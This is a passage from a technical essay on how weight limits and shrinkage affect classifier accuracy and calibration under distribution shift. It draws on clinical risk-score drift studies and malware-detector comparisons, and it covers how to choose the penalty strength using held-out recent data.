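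Corruption benchmarks such as CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C directly measure how a network responds to blur, noise, fog and other disturbances added to ordinary test images at several strengths. A fair test of a Lipschitz bound would take bounded and unbounded networks that are equally accurate on ordinary images and compare them on the corrupted ones, as Newhouse and colleagues did with adversarial attacks.

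Evidence from related methods is mixed. In *Laplacian Networks* (2018), a penalty that encourages smoother changes inside the network slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images but made networks more robust to deformed ones. Training with nearly orthogonal layers raised ordinary accuracy in the same experiments, so a mild constraint on the singular values need not reduce it. Taori and colleagues' video tests showed that a more stable model can still perform worse if its starting accuracy is low.

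The same problem is severe for today's bounded networks on ImageNet. The larger fine-tuned CLIP model was 76.8 percent accurate on the newly collected photographs of ImageNet-V2, almost 20 points above the best LipNeXt result on ordinary ImageNet images. Even if the bound prevented any loss from the shift, LipNeXt would remain far behind. An engineer would have reason to choose LipNeXt only if small worst-case changes were a specific concern, for example because an attacker could alter the images.

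## Choosing the strength of the limit and counting its cost

A bounded network can lose little accuracy when the data shift and still be less accurate than an unbounded one, so the value of a limit depends on the classifier's accuracy over its whole time in use. Hospital risk scores are well suited to measuring this, because hospitals record what later happened to each patient and researchers can run an old model on years of later admissions.

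A typical risk score is a logistic regression. It converts the score f(x) into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−f(x))), of an outcome such as the patient developing a kidney injury in hospital. Medical researchers usually call a limit on the weights "shrinkage".

### Ranking, calibration and decisions

The area under the curve, or AUC, measures how well a model ranks patients. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the event got a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

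Calibration is the agreement between predicted and actual risks. The simplest check compares the average predicted risk with the share of patients who had the event. To check the spread of the predictions, researchers fit a second logistic regression to new patients, with the original model's score as its only feature. That feature's weight is the calibration slope. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme. *Perioperative risk scores* gives the example of a model that predicts a risk near 100 percent for patients whose actual risk is 75 percent.

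Decisions usually depend on a threshold, such as treating everyone whose predicted risk exceeds 20 percent. Suppose the model gives an average patient a risk of 7.7 percent and a second patient 30 percent. Halving all the weights while keeping the average patient's prediction the same lowers the second patient's to 16 percent. The order of the patients doesn't change, so the AUC stays the same, but the second patient no longer gets treatment. If the hospital then lowers its threshold to restore the old false alarm rate, every decision is the same as before.

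A model can therefore pass one test and fail another. In *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, a random forest (a method that combines many decision trees) predicted which thyroid cancers would resist radioiodine treatment. Its AUC on patients from elsewhere was close to 0.90, but only 61 cancers resisted treatment for every 100 it predicted, and the calibration slope was 0.304.

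### Kidney-injury models followed for nine years

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) trained seven models, including plain and penalised logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network. They used data from admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003, then tested the models on admissions from the next nine years.

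All the models kept their ability to rank patients but overestimated the risk. The overestimate grew over time for the regressions and stayed small for the random forest and the neural network. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* gives an AUC of roughly 0.75 throughout, while the share of patients with a kidney injury fell from 7.7 to 6.2 percent. It also describes a more extreme case, the heart surgery score EuroSCORE, which predicted an average death rate of 5.6 percent at the start of an eleven-year period in Britain and Ireland, when the actual rate was 4.1 percent. By the end it predicted 7.6 percent, and the actual rate was 2.8 percent.

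A weight penalty can't correct this kind of error, because it normally leaves the offset b alone. Even a model with all its weights at zero would still predict a risk of 7.7 percent for everyone after the true rate had fallen to 6.2. Suppose the rate fell because every patient's odds fell by about 21 percent. A patient with a predicted risk of 12 percent would then have a true risk of 9.7 percent, and a hospital that treats patients above 10 percent would treat this one unnecessarily. Subtracting 0.23 from every score would correct all the predictions. The review *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* similarly concludes that simple models and local recalibration matter more than complicated architectures when a model moves to a new hospital.

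A penalty may help more when the mix of patients changes. *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (2018) repeated the comparison for deaths within 30 days, training on 2006 admissions and testing on those from 2007 to 2013. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* reports that, when predicting deaths, logistic regression with an l2 penalty drifted about as little as the random forest and was less sensitive than other regressions to changes in the mix of patients. It reports no such advantage for kidney injury, where the links between features and outcome had also changed. This is consistent with a penalty helping more under covariate shift than under concept shift, but it is one favourable result for one outcome, and the comparison did not vary the strength of the penalty.

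### Why shrinkage is unreliable in small samples

Even without a shift, a penalty may not improve a particular model. *Regression shrinkage methods for clinical prediction models do not guarantee improved performance* (Van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues, 2020) simulated 60 situations with 1,000 training samples each and tested every model on a million new patients from the same population. Its results therefore concern only overfitting.

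The table shows the typical error in the calibration slope for one situation, where five features are useful and half the patients have the event. The error is on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means no error and 0.69 means the slope is typically wrong by a factor of two.

| Training patients | No shrinkage | l2 penalty | l1 penalty | Uniform shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.25 | 2.23 | 4.05 | 0.94 |
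| 100 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 500 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Van Calster and colleagues chose the strength of the l1 and l2 penalties by cross-validation. Uniform shrinkage instead multiplies all the weights by a single factor, which they estimated by refitting the model to random resamples of the training data and averaging the refitted models' calibration slopes on the original data.

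Both penalties made the typical error much worse with 30 patients and slightly better with 100. Across the situations, shrinkage brought the slope closer to 1 on average but usually made it vary more from sample to sample. Most methods also tended to shrink least in the samples that needed it most, probably because cross-validation uses the same sample. When chance makes the features look too predictive in that sample, they also look predictive in cross-validation, which then selects a weak penalty.

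Van Calster and colleagues also describe a real model for diagnosing ovarian cancer, which its developers built from data on 754 patients, choosing among more than 40 candidate predictors. Its slope on 312 other patients was 1.09, so its predictions were slightly too moderate, even though one would expect such a model to be overfitted. Multiplying the weights by 0.89, the factor given by a standard formula, would have raised the slope to 1.09/0.89, or 1.22, and made the calibration worse.

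More data reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations* found that penalties still made performance slightly more variable at the recommended sample sizes. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) points out that a better average slope does not guarantee a better chance of getting an acceptable model, which matters because a hospital uses only one model. The usual tuning method may cause part of the problem. In *Alternatives to default shrinkage methods can improve prediction accuracy, calibration, and coverage*, van de Wiel, Leday and colleagues (2025) trace much of the criticism of shrinkage to using a single cross-validated penalty and argue that available alternatives can do better.

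### Penalised models in other databases and later years

The largest recent comparison across data sources is by Fridgeirsson, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing penalization methods for linear models on large observational health data*. They used records of patients with depression to predict 21 outcomes, such as stroke and insomnia, within a year of diagnosis. They trained 840 logistic regressions with different penalties on five US databases and tested each model on the four databases it was not trained on. The populations differed a lot, with an average age of 34 in one database and 75 in another.

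The l1 penalty and a mixture of l1 and l2 gave the best AUC on both the original database and the others. The average difference between the best and worst methods was 2.8 points in both tests. Ordinary validation was therefore enough to choose the right kind of penalty for ranking. Two methods that keep very few features, typically 13 to 17, had the best calibration on the original database, but no method was clearly best elsewhere. Fridgeirsson and colleagues did not include an unpenalised model, so we can't tell from their results how much any penalty helped.

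*Evaluation of Feature Selection Methods for Preserving Machine Learning Performance* (2023) also found little difference between penalties when it compared l2 models with sparser l1 models on intensive-care records from 2008 to 2019. The l1 models kept only a small fraction of the features, yet performed about as well as the l2 models both in the original period and later. Models that kept the features chosen on the 2008–2010 data but had their weights retrained on 2017–2019 data generally matched new models that could use every feature, so recent data mattered more than the choice between these penalties.

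### A smaller drop can come from a worse model

Papers on distribution shift often report the drop, which is performance before the shift minus performance after it. A strong enough penalty can always reduce the drop, because it pushes the weights towards zero. A model with all its weights at zero gives every patient the same score, so its AUC is 0.5 in every year and hospital, and its drop is zero.

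In the simulations of *Re-evaluation of the comparative effectiveness of bootstrap-based optimism correction methods*, penalties that can set weights to zero sometimes removed every feature when samples were small. The paper excluded these models from its evaluation as nonsensical, but they would have ranked first in a comparison of drops alone.

A partly shrunken model can be misleading in the same way, like the image classifiers in Taori and colleagues' video tests that were stable but less accurate. A fair report gives both models' accuracy before and after the shift.

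### How long the classifier must last

Suppose a plain detector starts with a detection rate of 76 percent and loses 3 percentage points a month, while one with limited weights starts at 66 percent and loses 1 point a month. After t months their rates are 76 − 3t and 66 − t, so both are at 61 percent after 5 months.

However, the limited detector has not yet made up for its earlier losses at that point. Over T months, its average is 66 − 0.5T and the unlimited detector's is 76 − 1.5T, so the averages are equal at T = 10. In general, if the starting gap is g points and the monthly declines differ by s points, the lines cross after g/s months and the averages are equal after 2g/s months.

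| Months between retrainings | Average detection, plain | Average detection, limited |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71.5% | 64.5% |
| 10 | 61% | 61% |
| 20 | 46% | 56% |

The table assumes that retraining returns each detector to its starting level. Frequent retraining then favours the plain detector.

An engineer can measure the starting gap before deployment but must guess the difference in decline. If that difference is 1 point a month instead of 2, the averages are equal only after 20 months. Past data are a rough guide at best, since restricting drifting features in Android detectors took about ten months to produce a net benefit in one test and more than four years in another. Real declines also level off or reverse, so averaging measured monthly results is safer than extending a straight line.

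### Counting the extra misses

A small drop in accuracy can mean many more errors. Suppose 10,000 of the million items a service receives each day are malicious. If limiting the weights lowers the detection rate by 1.9 points at the same false alarm rate, the service misses about 190 more malicious items a day, or about 69,000 a year. Overall accuracy falls by 0.019 points, which would appear as zero in most reports.

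A detector's false alarm rate can change after a shift even if its threshold stays the same. A threshold that gave 1 percent false alarms on the training data might give 3 percent after a shift. That would mean almost 30,000 false alarms a day instead of 10,000, and the detector would catch some of the malware only because it was flagging more items. To compare the two detectors fairly, an engineer can use recent harmless items to reset both thresholds so that the false alarm rates match.

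An engineer has to weigh the extra misses against the attacks that the limit stops. In the 2025 Android competition, Sec-SVM detected 1.9 percentage points less of the unaltered malware than plain Drebin and 14.5 points more of the malware with 25 altered features, at slightly different false alarm rates. At those detection rates, Sec-SVM catches more malware overall if attackers alter more than about 12 percent of it in this way (1.9/(1.9 + 14.5) = 0.116). An engineer who expects only ordinary drift can't count this gain.

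### Choosing a penalty without data from the future

Engineers usually choose λ by cross-validation on the training data, which, as in the ridge regression examples, favours whatever penalty suits that source.

Choosing λ on the shifted test data, as in Globerson and Roweis's tests with missing pixels, has the opposite fault, because it gives the method information that nobody has at deployment. Such results show what the best penalty could achieve, which may be more than an engineer could get by choosing one in advance.

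In practice, an engineer can choose the penalty by holding out the most recent data to stand in for future data. With records from 2018 to 2024, the engineer could train a model for each candidate penalty on the data up to the end of 2022, choose the penalty that does best on 2023, and test that choice once on 2024. The engineer can then train the final model on all the data with the chosen penalty. If the hospital will update its model only every two years, the held-out period should also cover two years, because a shorter one would favour penalties that are too weak. For a model that must work in new hospitals, the engineer can leave out one hospital at a time and choose the penalty with the best average result on the hospitals left out.

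Ellenbach, Boulesteix and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Outcome Prediction Across Data Sources Through Robust Parameter Tuning*, tested this idea on 15 collections of gene activity measurements. The task, predicting a patient's sex from 2,500 genes, has no medical use, but it allowed the same test on every collection. They trained on one collection, tuned on a second and tested on the other 13, and did this for all 210 ordered pairs of training and tuning collections.

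With an l1 penalty, tuning on the second collection gave a clearly higher AUC than cross-validation within the first, but with an l2 penalty the two approaches did not differ notably. Part of the l1 gain may come from having more data for tuning, because the advantage almost disappeared when Ellenbach and colleagues gave both approaches equal amounts.

Ellenbach and colleagues also tried making the penalty deliberately stronger than cross-validation suggested. They took the strongest penalty whose error, defined as 1 − AUC, stayed below 1.5 times the lowest error. If the best AUC is 0.80, this rule picks the strongest penalty with an AUC above 0.70. The rule worked well with the l1 penalty but badly with the l2 penalty, where the models already ranked patients poorly and lost still more information. Using the second collection to choose the multiple, from 1 to 2, avoided most of this damage.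 They recommend that version, and the free R package *RobustPrediction* (CRAN, 2024) implements it.

A common alternative is to choose the strongest penalty whose cross-validation result is within one standard error of the best. Ellenbach and colleagues point out that this rule is flawed as a defence against shift, because the standard error shrinks as the training set grows, while the difference between hospitals does not shrink in the same way. With plenty of data, the rule therefore chooses almost the same penalty as ordinary cross-validation.

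The data used for tuning can't also be used for the final test. Ellenbach and colleagues found that the AUC was much higher on the second collection than on the other 13, even when they tuned and tested on separate patients within it. They concluded that the penalty had adapted to that collection. However, they calculated the AUC for the other 13 by pooling them, and pooling can itself lower the AUC. Suppose two laboratories each have one negative and one positive patient, with scores of 1 and 2 in the first laboratory and 11 and 12 in the second. The AUC is 1 within each laboratory but 0.75 when pooled, because the first laboratory's positive patient scores below the second's negative one. Part of the difference Ellenbach and colleagues found may therefore come from pooling rather than from the penalty adapting.

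When only one outside source is available, Ellenbach and colleagues propose tuning a model within the training source, testing it on the outside source, and reporting the result as a cautious estimate. The engineer can then use the outside source to tune the model that will be deployed.

### Evidence from live use

No hospital or security company appears to have published a live trial that varied only the strength of the penalty. The evidence on clinical models comes from simulations and past records, and the Android results come from archived apps.

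Past records leave out the effects of using the model. If a warning leads doctors to prevent a kidney injury, the new records show a high predicted risk and no injury, which looks like a false alarm. A better model may therefore appear to lose accuracy after deployment, and retraining on those records could make the next model predict low risk for similar patients. A hospital could compare penalties more fairly by running models with different penalties on the same patients and showing doctors the predictions of only one, chosen at random for each ward or period.
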